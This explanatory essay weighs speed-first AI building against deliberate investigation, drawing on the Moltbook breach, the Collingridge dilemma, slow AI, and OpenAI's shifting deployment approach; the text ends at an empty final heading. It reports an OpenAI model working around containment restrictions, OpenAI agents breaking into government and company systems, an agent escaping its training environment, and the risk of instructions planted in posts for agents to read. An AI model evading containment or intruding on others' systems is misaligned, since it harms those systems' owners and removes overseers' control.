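# Building AI before its consequences are considered: speed-first and deliberate research

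## Background: what can be built and what should be built

Speed-first development means building or releasing a capability (something that an AI system, or a person using one, can do) as soon as it becomes possible and dealing with its effects afterwards. Deliberate research means finding out what a capability does, whom it affects and whether anyone wants it before building or releasing it. Engineers and scientists argued over this choice long before AI, but AI has made it easier to write software, run experiments and produce research. Investigation, which includes reading, testing, review and talking to the people a project will affect, still takes a good deal of human time. The worry is that people and companies will build first and look into the effects later because building is easier.

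### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht began work on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. People could read along, but only agents were supposed to post. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. It can operate websites, spreadsheets and calendars, whereas an ordinary chatbot only converses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box*). Schlicht described the site he wanted to his own agent, and the agent wrote it. He "didn't write one line of code", according to the Reuters report *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (Sriram, 2026). Making software by describing it to an AI system, often without reading the code, is called vibe coding.

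Accounts differ on how long Schlicht took to build Moltbook. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* dates the start to that Wednesday, and Lichtenberg dates the launch to the same day, which would mean the work took hours. The title of TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Schlicht, *Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (2026), gives a longer time. Five days after Schlicht began, the site claimed 1.5 million agents as users.

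By then researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, had found that anyone could get into Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code it sent to every browser. Supabase, the hosted database service Moltbook used, expects developers to publish such keys. The key only identifies the project, provided the developer has also turned on row level security, a set of rules about who may see or change each record. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone who copied the key had the powers of an administrator.

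The database held about 1.5 million authentication tokens (the credentials an agent uses to log in to its account), 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained keys to accounts with another company, OpenAI. Reuters gave a lower count of email addresses, "more than 6,000". Most of the difference is probably due to a table of 29,631 sign-ups for a planned product, which Wiz discovered last.

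Strangers could write to the database as well as read it. Wiz proved this by editing a live post, and an attacker could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Schlicht's team finished fixing it at 01:00, after four rounds of repairs that kept revealing further exposures. In 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher who had found the vulnerability independently, said he kept seeing the same pattern: "ship fast, capture attention, figure out security later."

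### Three separate questions

Could someone build Moltbook? Plainly yes, and one person did it in days at most.

Some of Moltbook's effects could have been foreseen with almost no effort. The missing rules were a well-known kind of error, and a competent stranger needed only minutes to find it. Other effects were harder to foresee. An agent that prepares its owner's tax return might post the owner's income. Schlicht acknowledged this risk in the interview, when the filter meant to catch such posts had not yet been built. Nor did anyone know quite how agents belonging to thousands of different people would behave together. Researchers at Stanford and Google had put 25 agents into a simulated town in 2023, and Platformer judged that much of what happened on Moltbook was in line with earlier experiments like this. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called the site the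 first case to combine scale with the messiness of the real world, and it is hard to see how a small laboratory trial could have reproduced that combination.

A separate question is whether Moltbook should exist. Schlicht said he wanted to give his agent a purpose more ambitious than managing to-do lists and email. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought the site might be a passing fad. Meta, the owner of Facebook, valued it enough to buy it six weeks after the launch. The four repairs did not answer this question, because even a perfectly secure Moltbook would have let software carrying people's private information exchange messages with software run by strangers. Many of those people had no say, since an agent that reads its owner's email also reads what other people wrote to the owner.

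The case is weaker evidence for deliberate research than it first looks. Wiz concluded that the answer was "not to slow down vibe coding" but to make its tools safe by default, so that a new database has the rules switched on. That default would have prevented this leak without taking an hour of Schlicht's time. It would not have helped with the tax return, though, and a person would still have to stop and ask whether the site was a good idea.

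### Who is building

Schlicht is an example of one kind of builder, the person with a coding agent, who can now reach a million users with no colleagues, no release process and no one whose job is to object. A Wiz researcher told Fortune (2026) that Wiz had found Moltbook's security hole in many other vibe-coded applications. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the security firm Claroc counted 35,578 live apps that opened without a sign-in.

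Research groups produce analyses and findings more often than products. The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists 'vibe code'?* describes brilliant researchers who spent months learning to carry out analyses that an agent could now generate in hours. But someone who has learned a method slowly usually knows what it assumes. An agent may smooth brain-scan data in a certain way because its training examples did, without reasoning about the experiment at hand, and the group may then publish a result that none of its members can defend. If the result is false, other scientists may build on it, and the error can go unnoticed for a long time.

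Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general AI models, and individuals and research groups build with them. A company's decision to release a model therefore affects what millions of other people will be able to do, and the company will never hear from most of them.

In late 2026, AI agents often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Other employers have followed. *The Guardians Can't Keep Up*, by the blogger tickasme, cites an April 2026 report by Faros AI, which analysed two years of data from 22,000 developers and concluded that AI had become the main author of code in most organisations.

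### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the argument about when to investigate goes back to David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England and published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), he started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that the technology has or will have such effects, and they must be able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time.

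Early in a technology's life, change is easy but nobody knows what needs changing (the information problem). Later, the harm is visible but the technology has become hard to alter (the power problem). Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes Collingridge's description of this dilemma, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

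Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars with little effort, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, the effects of leaded petrol or how cars would rearrange social life. Seventy years later these effects were obvious, but hardly anyone could do much about them. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. People come to depend on them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the constituencies that grow up around a technology and have an interest in keeping it going.

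Croy objects that the dilemma is too stark, because few technologies are wholly new and prediction comes in degrees. Someone introducing an electric car in 1990 could forecast its consequences far better than anyone could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. The objection seems right, and it matters for AI because it replaces an all-or-nothing puzzle with the practical question of how much a given builder could have known beforehand, and with how much effort. Moltbook's builder could have learned nearly everything about the database in minutes, and something about how the agents would behave from earlier experiments.

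Making software easier to build worsens the dilemma in one way and eases it in another. On tickasme's account, faster deployment shortens the period in which people know enough to act and can still act. A site that gathers 1.5 million accounts in five days has users, imitators and investors before anyone has studied it. But some changes also become easier, and Schlicht's team closed the database in under three hours. Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and at low cost. How much this helps depends on what went wrong, since a developer can rewrite code in an evening but can't retrieve a private message that a stranger has already copied.

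### The pacing problem, and speed and pace

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Policy writers often discuss it alongside the Collingridge dilemma, as the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) does, but the two are distinct. Passing laws faster would not resolve the dilemma, because it would not help legislators predict a new technology's effects. Even if everyone knew those effects, the pacing problem would remain as long as rules took years to write and products took weeks to build.

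*Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) uses ChatGPT as its example of regulation lagging behind technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, and within months people were using it in education, law and healthcare. Italy temporarily banned it over privacy concerns, and the European Union sped up negotiations on its AI Act to cover the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The paper gives several reasons for the lag: regulators tend to act after harm has occurred, they know less than developers do, and a system's risk changes with its use, so a harmless customer-service chatbot becomes hazardous when somebody asks it for mental health advice. But regulation does not always lag this way. Italy's regulator acted within months because a general privacy law already existed, and the lag is worst where no existing rule covers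 the new conduct.

The two broad ways to narrow the gap are to make government institutions faster and to slow the technology. Discussions of slowing down easily become confused unless they distinguish speed from pace. Speed is output per unit of time. Pace is how that speed is distributed over time, including where the work stops for judgement. Suppose two developers each spend five days on the same application. One publishes on the first day and spends the other four repairing what users break. The other also finishes the code on the first day, but spends the next three having strangers attack it and asking the people whose data it will hold what they think, then makes corrections and publishes on the fifth. Both have produced one working application in five days, so their speed is the same, but the difference in pace mainly affects people who used the first developer's application during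 the first four days.

A pause for judgement can therefore add very little delay, but this depends on the question. Rearranging a five-day week will not show what a product does to children's reading over several years, so a builder who insists on knowing that first must accept a real loss of speed.

### "Move fast and break things"

The best-known slogan of speed-first development came from Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's co-founder and chief executive, used it as a rule for the company's engineers, and in early 2012 explained it to investors in a letter published with the company's plans to sell shares on the stock market. The thought was that a company which never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. In 2014 Facebook swapped the slogan for a tamer one about moving fast "with stable infrastructure", but the original stuck. (Schlicht named the agent that built Moltbook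 Clawd Clawderberg, in tribute to Zuckerberg, whose company now owns the site.)

According to tickasme, the slogan was a bet that largely worked in consumer software, where a team can patch a broken feature and users complain and move on. The same bet looks worse when an agent has write access to a company's finances and other agents rely on what it does. This seems a fair reading of the original slogan, which was advice to people working on a website.

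### Where people disagree

Three positions recur in arguments about AI. Some people want builders to investigate before they build, arguing that many harms are foreseeable and some are permanent. Others want them to build first and learn from use, arguing that real users reveal problems and benefits no study would have predicted and that delay withholds benefits. Supporters of a third position, pacing the frontier, would slow the growth of the most advanced systems' capabilities so that safeguards and oversight can keep up, without stopping development.

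Five disputed points do most to decide between them:

- Whether AI tools really lead people to build more and check less. If they do not, the worry about cheap building loses much of its force.
- How AI differs from earlier technologies, many of which societies did learn to manage after the fact.
- What people can learn by waiting, and what they can learn only by building.
- Whether the practices meant to make researchers and developers stop and think have any effect on what they go on to do.
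- Whether a company can slow down while its competitors do not.

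## The case for investigating before building

Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason to investigate any technology early, while people can still change it. AI has prompted a narrower argument about costs. When building was expensive, builders had a selfish reason to find out early whether an idea was any good, which also gave other people some protection. If AI makes building cheap but leaves investigation expensive, most of that reason disappears, along with the protection.

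### How cheap building could crowd out investigation

Suppose a small company can afford to build one product a year and has twenty ideas. To choose one, the staff debate the options, estimate demand, talk to customers and ask an engineer what might go wrong. They do this mostly to protect the company's money. But asking whether people will object to the company holding their data also protects those people, even if the company only cares because a scandal would waste a year's work.

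Now suppose an AI agent can build any of the twenty products in an afternoon. The company no longer needs to choose, so it never holds the meeting at which someone might have objected. It can build them all and see which ones people use. The company has much less to lose by skipping investigation, even though investigating is no harder than before.

A working prototype then shifts the burden of argument from its supporters to its sceptics. Once colleagues have seen a demonstration and a few hundred users have signed up, supporters no longer have to explain why anyone should build it, and sceptics have to explain why everyone should give up something that works. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because people grow attached to things partly through the work they put in. Someone who has spent two hours on an application should find it easier to throw away than someone who has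 spent a year. Building quickly may therefore weaken the builder's attachment while leaving the pressure from users, investors and competitors as strong as ever.

The builder also bears little of the harm. At Moltbook, most of the exposed data belonged to other people.

The expense of building was never a very good filter, though, because it favours ideas that will make money, and these needn't be the safest or most useful ones. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, described an example to the interviewer Cleo Abram in April 2026. DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Working out a single shape with X-rays could take years and hundreds of thousands of dollars, so biologists had to choose their proteins carefully. DeepMind at first planned a service that would take requests one at a time. Then, during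 a meeting, Hassabis worked out that at about ten seconds per protein they could predict all 200 million known proteins within a year. (One machine would need about 63 years, so this would take a few dozen machines.) Predicting them all would probably be less work than setting up the service.

DeepMind predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins and released them for free. Hassabis said this greatly helped researchers working on malaria and leishmaniasis, diseases that drug companies had neglected because they see little money in them. When each structure was expensive to determine, researchers had to choose which proteins to study, and these diseases were passed over. Removing that expense helped the people it had excluded, so supporters of investigating first can't simply argue for keeping building expensive. They need to show that a deliberate check would work better than the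 accidental one that high costs used to provide.

### A simple model

Some arithmetic shows when a builder who cares only about their own time would investigate first. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that investigation would stop the project.
- *B* is the number of hours it takes to build.
- *h* is the harm the builder would personally bear if a bad project went ahead, converted into hours.
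- *I* is the number of hours it takes to investigate.

Someone who builds first always spends *B* hours and, with probability *q*, also suffers *h*, so the expected cost is *B* + *qh*. Someone who investigates first always spends *I* hours, and then builds only if the project survives. The expected cost is *I* + (1 − *q*)*B*. Investigating first is cheaper when *I* + (1 − *q*)*B* < *B* + *qh*, which simplifies to

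*q*(*B* + *h*) > *I*.

Suppose an investigation takes 10 hours and would stop three projects in ten, and the builder bears none of the harm. If the project takes 40 hours to build, investigating saves an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 hours, so it is worthwhile. If AI cuts the building time to 2 hours, investigating saves only 0.6 hours and still takes 10. The builder saves time by skipping the investigation whenever building takes less than about 33 hours, even though the project is no less likely to be a bad one. At 2 hours, this holds even for a project that is certain to fail, because building it and watching it fail is quicker than investigating.

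Legal liability, a reputation to protect or a conscience would all raise *h*. But for the two-hour project, *h* would have to exceed about 31 hours for investigating to be worthwhile.

To count the harm to society, replace *h* with the total harm to everyone. If a bad release makes 1,000 users each spend six minutes on, say, changing a password, the total is 100 hours. Then 0.3 × (2 + 100) = 30.6 hours, about three times as long as investigating would take. Everyone else would want the builder to investigate, but the builder would still have no selfish reason to do it. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the person who causes it an externality.

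Under the model, there is also a reason to investigate before building rather than waiting until just before release. Once the product exists, investigation can no longer save building hours. It can only prevent harm, so it is worthwhile when *qh* > *I*. A builder who bears no harm has no reason to investigate at this stage, however long the building took. Attachment to the prototype also lowers *q*, because the same bad news is less likely to stop a project that people have come to like. With *h* = 40, investigating a two-hour project beforehand is worth 0.3 × 42 = 12.6 hours. If attachment cuts *q* to 0.1, investigating afterwards is worth only 4 hours.

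The model understates the value of investigation because it counts stopping the project as the only useful result. Investigation often leads to a better project instead. For example, Moltbook's builder could have kept the site and switched on the missing access rules.

In another respect, the model overstates the value of investigating, because it leaves out what else the builder could do with the time. In a 40-hour week, a builder who never investigates can finish 20 two-hour projects, of which 14 are sound and 6 are bad. A builder who investigates every idea for 10 hours spends an average of 11.4 hours per idea and finishes about two and a half projects, all of them sound. If each bad project does 100 hours of harm to other people and each sound one does more than about 52 hours of good, the builder who never investigates does more net good.

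That is a serious argument for building first, but it gets weaker if someone other than the builder can investigate. It also gets weaker if a few projects do enormous harm, because an average of 100 hours per bad project then badly understates the stakes.

### When AI makes investigation cheaper too

The main objection to the cheap-tools argument is that AI can speed up investigation as well as building. An agent that writes code can also read it, attack it, write tests and search for earlier failures of similar products. If AI cuts *I* from 10 hours to half an hour, investigating the two-hour project is worthwhile again, because 0.6 is more than 0.5.

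When the builder bears no harm, only the ratio of the two costs matters, and investigating pays if *I*/*B* is less than *q*. The ratio was 10/40 before AI arrived. If AI makes both tasks twenty times faster, the ratio is 0.5/2, which is the same number. The argument therefore needs building costs to fall faster than investigation costs, and nobody can establish that by pointing out that building has become cheap. (Whether people with AI tools do in fact check less is a matter for measurement.)

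Whether AI speeds up investigating more than building probably depends on the kind of investigation. Human researchers found the hole in Moltbook's database within minutes, and an agent told to look for missing access rules should be able to do the same. Asking people whether they mind strangers' software reading their messages still takes as long as they need to think and reply. An AI system can guess their answers, but that doesn't give them a say in the decision. Some effects show up only after months of use. A builder who has run a hundred automated tests might reasonably feel that they have finished investigating, when they have done only the part that AI made faster.

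So the objection holds for many security flaws and other technical faults. It is much weaker against the arguments for consulting people and for understanding what one has made, which are what most advocates of investigating first care about.

### Asking the people affected

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led a Google team on AI ethics. The company fired her in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The published paper asked researchers to "take a step back" and consider how big a model was too big, as Skuse recounts in *Slow AI*. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations. According to The Next Web, DAIR encourages researchers to analyse the end goals and possible risks of their work from the start.

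Gebru accepts that this is slow and expensive. The Root's *Timnit Gebru and Other Black Women Researchers* quotes her as saying of DAIR's values that "we can't achieve them without slowing down" and without spending more on each project. In the model's terms, she wants *I* to go up, because a cheap investigation is likely to leave out the people most exposed to harm.

Gebru doesn't expect individual researchers to manage this by being conscientious. At an event co-sponsored by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, she argued that however much people discuss ethics, the work won't happen unless their institutions allow for it. This fits the model well, since a researcher whose employer rewards finished products and ignores harm to outsiders has a low *h* at work, whatever they believe privately. DAIR's answer is to change who pays, which seems sensible, although an independent institute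 can only set the pace of its own projects.

People often describe Gebru's work as slow AI. Skuse traces the idea to a short manifesto that Jeremy Crampton, a professor at Newcastle University, wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2020. Crampton asked people to consider whether AI is the best solution to a given problem, to resist the rhetoric around it, and to develop it with local communities without treating them as sources of data. AIxDESIGN, a network of more than 8,000 people that grew out of conversations between designers and artists, took up slow AI in 2024. A year later the poet Sam Illingworth started a weekly series of exercises, also called slow AI, to help people use AI without handing over their creative decisions.

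Skuse adds that slow AI is "not an anti-AI concept". The concept is loose, covering a company that trains smaller models, a designer who consults a neighbourhood, and a student who wonders whether to visit the library before asking a chatbot. Skuse also hopes that slow AI will limit job losses, by spreading AI skills widely and favouring tools that assist people over those that replace them. Those might be good policies, but a government could pursue them quickly or slowly, and it isn't clear that slowness helps. The idea is most convincing where the slow part is consultation, because consultation takes other people's time, which a builder in a hurry doesn't allow for.

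A more detailed account of what investigation should involve comes from Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who published *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* in 2013. Responsible innovation is an approach to research policy that tries to bring questions about a technology's purposes and effects into the research itself. The framework has four parts:

- Anticipation means asking "what if?" about a range of plausible outcomes, without pretending to predict which will happen.
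- Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own purposes and assumptions, and the limits of what they know.
- Inclusion means bringing in the public and the people a project will affect, early enough for their views to matter.
- Responsiveness means being able and willing to change course because of what the other three turn up.

For Moltbook, anticipation would have meant asking what happens when an agent posts its owner's income. Reflexivity would have meant Schlicht asking who else wanted agents to have a grander purpose than managing email, and inclusion would have meant talking to some of the people who write to the agents' owners. These steps would have achieved nothing without responsiveness, which here means Schlicht being prepared to delay or redesign the site.

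Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten drew on a British research project called SPICE, which studied whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. The researchers wanted to test some of the engineering by pumping water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground. The test would have released only water, but the funders still made it depend on an independent panel's judgement. The panel asked whether the test was safe and legal, whether the team had thought about how others might use the technology, and whether it had tried to understand what the public thought of it. The panel was satisfied that the test was safe and legal but wanted more work on the other questions. The funders postponed the test in 2011. The researchers cancelled it the next year, citing a dispute over a patent application and the lack of rules for this kind of research, and continued their laboratory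 and modelling work.

SPICE is a useful example because it posed almost no immediate harm. People objected to where the research might lead, which an ordinary safety check would not have covered. But SPICE had public funders who could withhold the money, and a person building an application with a coding agent has no such funder. The framework also lists what a builder should ask but not how long to spend asking. A panel that suits a climate experiment would be absurd for an application built in two hours to help one household plan its meals.

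### Understanding each step

Hassabis has a different reason for going slowly. He thinks the builders themselves should understand what they are making. His concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less everything a human mind can. He told Abram that, ideally, the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI in something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next. He said this might have taken "maybe a decade or even two decades longer", and he thought the delay would make sense given the stakes.

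Hassabis also answers the complaint that delay withholds benefits. While the careful work on AGI went on, companies could have built many specialised systems like AlphaFold, which could have given people new medicines, materials and energy sources. This answers only part of the complaint, because people now use general models to summarise documents and think through ideas, and on Hassabis's plan they might have waited another decade or two for that.

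Hassabis's account of why it didn't happen is a problem for anyone who puts much faith in anticipation, because the people who knew most about the technology failed to predict what the public would do with it. Some of them had thought about it for decades. Language was far easier for AI than even the optimists had expected. Several laboratories had chatbots, but their developers were so aware of the flaws that they didn't see how useful people would find them. OpenAI released ChatGPT as something close to a research experiment, and its success locked the companies into what he calls a "ferocious commercial pressure race".

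Hassabis grants that early release has had real benefits. It speeds up progress, gives ordinary people systems that are only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and lets society adjust in steps instead of facing AGI all at once. He also said that developers can't fully understand their systems until millions of people have tried them, however good the internal testing. This can be reconciled with his wish to keep AI in the laboratory longer if the two concern different questions. Scientists can study how a model works without releasing it, but they can't find out how people will use and misuse it until people have it. A CERN for AI would have been good for the first kind of research but poor for learning about use and misuse.

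Hassabis has urged caution elsewhere too. He told Time that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (*DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*). But the company he ran released general models to the public, and he described himself to Abram as a pragmatic engineer who has to deal with the world as he finds it. By October 2026 he had become the company's chair, and The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reports his call for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities. His testimony is good evidence that a leading developer thought slower work would have been wiser. It is also evidence that such a belief has little effect on what a company does when its competitors are moving ahead, which is a problem for the case for pacing the frontier.

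Mathematicians have made the fullest argument that speed can defeat the purpose of the work. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration that one of them, Terence Tao, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

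The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they say solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. The proxy worked well for generations because solving a famous problem almost always required a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI company that treats famous problems as a benchmark can get the solution without the understanding that used to come with it. The medallists say such solutions often come out too quickly for anyone to write them up properly, identify the new methods or credit earlier work.

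This has the same structure as the argument about cheap software. A company that could afford only one product a year investigated its ideas to protect its money, and a mathematician who could find a proof only by hard thought gained understanding along the way. AI delivers the product or the proof directly, so the investigation and the understanding are lost unless somebody sets out to get them. Mathematics also shows that easy checking can leave much unsettled. A computer can easily verify a proof written in a suitable formal language, but people may still not know why the theorem is true or what else the method could do.

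Other mathematicians made similar arguments that year. Michael Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, wrote that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding, and worried that publicity from AI companies was distorting the public's picture of the subject. Harris had co-written an earlier statement, the Leiden Declaration, after wide consultation. Tao regretted that the medallists hadn't had time for a similar process, but they thought the matter too urgent to wait, even though they objected to haste themselves.

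The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with it in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), predicting that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept proofs that relied on computers, as well as the classification of finite simple groups, an argument spread over thousands of pages and decades of work that no single person can fully absorb. Nguyen argues that needing a whole community to make sense of an AI system's proof isn't necessarily a defect.

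Nguyen has a point, and it shows how a proof differs from a product like Moltbook. A leak is permanent, but mathematicians can study a proof ten years after a machine produces it and lose only time. They may not be able to recover the training that students would have gained by finding the proof themselves. The medallists note that they often give students problems chosen mainly to develop their skills. If a machine solves such a problem in an afternoon, a student who would have spent three years learning to solve it will have to learn some other way.

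## The case for building first and learning from use

People who want to build first rarely deny that understanding matters, but they think people often come to understand something by building it. They also think careful work beforehand has greater downsides for the public than it appears to.

### Building as a way of finding out

The model in the previous section treated building and investigating as separate activities with separate costs. In practice a prototype can be an investigation. Fred Brooks, who had managed the writing of a large operating system at IBM, told managers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to plan on throwing away their first version, because they would end up doing so anyway. People find out what they want from a program by trying one. (Brooks later thought this too simple and advised teams to grow a system gradually, with users trying it from early on.)

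When a first version took a year to build, building one was a very slow way to find an idea's faults. A builder might now spend two hours making a prototype with an AI agent and another hour watching five people use it. That is 3 hours, compared with the 10 hours assumed in the model for an investigation on paper. If both would reveal the same faults, the builder should build the prototype. A prototype may also improve consultation, because people who have seen an agent post a stranger's income can give a much more useful answer about whether they mind than people who have to imagine it.

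Some faults also appear only in use, even after careful testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. After testing the model, OpenAI gave a limited group inside the company access to it. The model sometimes worked around restrictions meant to contain it, behaviour the tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, since each action could look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

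OpenAI was evaluating its own work here, but it had little to gain by admitting that its tests had missed something, so the central finding is believable. The people who found these faults were using the model inside OpenAI, under monitoring, and the company could withdraw their access at any time. The finding is therefore a good argument for building an AI system and trying it on a small scale, but a much weaker one for releasing it to the public.

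The argument for public release has to rest on effects that appear only when many people take part. Moltbook may be an example, since nobody had seen agents belonging to thousands of strangers interact before, and Hassabis made the same point about chatbots. But consent is also hardest to get in these cases. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' policies, notes that OpenAI's users are "by design, part of the process" of finding safety problems. It also criticises OpenAI's safety standards for not specifying how safe a model must be before its first release. This criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI sets release criteria in its separate Preparedness Framework.

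Volunteers in a drug trial are told about the risks and can leave, while chatbot users have only clicked past some terms of use. Many users would probably accept the risks if a company explained them properly, and a company could recruit willing testers. It is harder to get consent from outsiders. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into government systems and those of several companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sam Altman described these incidents as lessons at a conference that November, and argued that contact with the real world is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of a New York Times story. The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part. Because a company can't ask everyone its users' agents might affect, the objection about consent is strongest for products that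 act on other people's property.

### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successive versions to the public and correcting them based on how they work in use. OpenAI made its fullest case for this in early 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company says it used to imagine AGI arriving at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, a developer could prepare only by treating each modest system as if it were far more dangerous than it was. OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because a developer can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

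Supporters of early release argue that it also lets society learn, because teachers, employers and legislators can adjust to a somewhat better system every few months instead of facing one enormous change.

This argument depends on each system being a good guide to the next. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi objects that AI has sometimes improved in sudden jumps, so lessons from current models may not carry over. OpenAI describes such lessons as "useful but not definitive". Use did reveal the problem with OpenAI's long-running model, but earlier models had been a poor guide because they usually gave up when something blocked them.

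Small steps also help only if someone studies each one before the next arrives. OpenAI was due to release its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Eight weeks is long enough for security researchers to find flaws and for OpenAI to see how people are using a model. But it is shorter than most school terms, so a researcher studying how a model affects children's reading will usually publish after most children have moved on to another model.

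OpenAI has since brought in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, to assess safety independently. Their assessments should help with how the models behave, but no one will learn much from them about schools.

To correct a release, a company must also be able to withdraw it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everyone or switch it off. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can keep a copy and retrain it to remove the safeguards. The company can then publish a better version but can't recall the old one. Iterative deployment is therefore a weak argument for publishing the weights of a model that might be dangerous. OpenAI says that before publishing weights, developers should consider how a malicious person could modify the model.

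OpenAI faced this choice in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. Fearing misuse, it first withheld the full model and released larger versions in stages over about nine months. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry "misplaced" in retrospect but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees with the company's account. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the gradual release was already iterative and that many safety experts thought it sensible given what people knew. Brundage seems right. GPT-2 proved harmless, but that doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because waiting delayed the full release by some months and OpenAI could not have undone a release that came too early.

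### How OpenAI's position changed

In early 2025, OpenAI already expected that some future model might be too risky for general release. It suggested limiting such a model to trusted users, or releasing tools the model had made instead of the model itself. In April 2026, Altman wrote that iterative deployment was not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expected periods when developers would have to work with governments to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

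OpenAI's releases changed as well. It initially limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners, under pressure from the Trump administration. It decided that Astra had crossed its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, given the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added stronger safeguards and released Astra to businesses first. Giving a few users access and widening it as evidence comes in is called staged release, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2.

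Katz (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* that Altman also said "more caution, not less caution, is warranted" at the November conference where he defended learning from the real world. Twelve days later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen over time, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check. OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

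In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But the company's approach to the most capable systems has changed. In early 2025 OpenAI mainly described releasing one system to learn how to make the next one safe. By late 2026 it wanted developers to demonstrate safety before they took the next step. This is a large concession to people who want to investigate first, from the company most closely associated with iterative deployment.

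### The cost of delay

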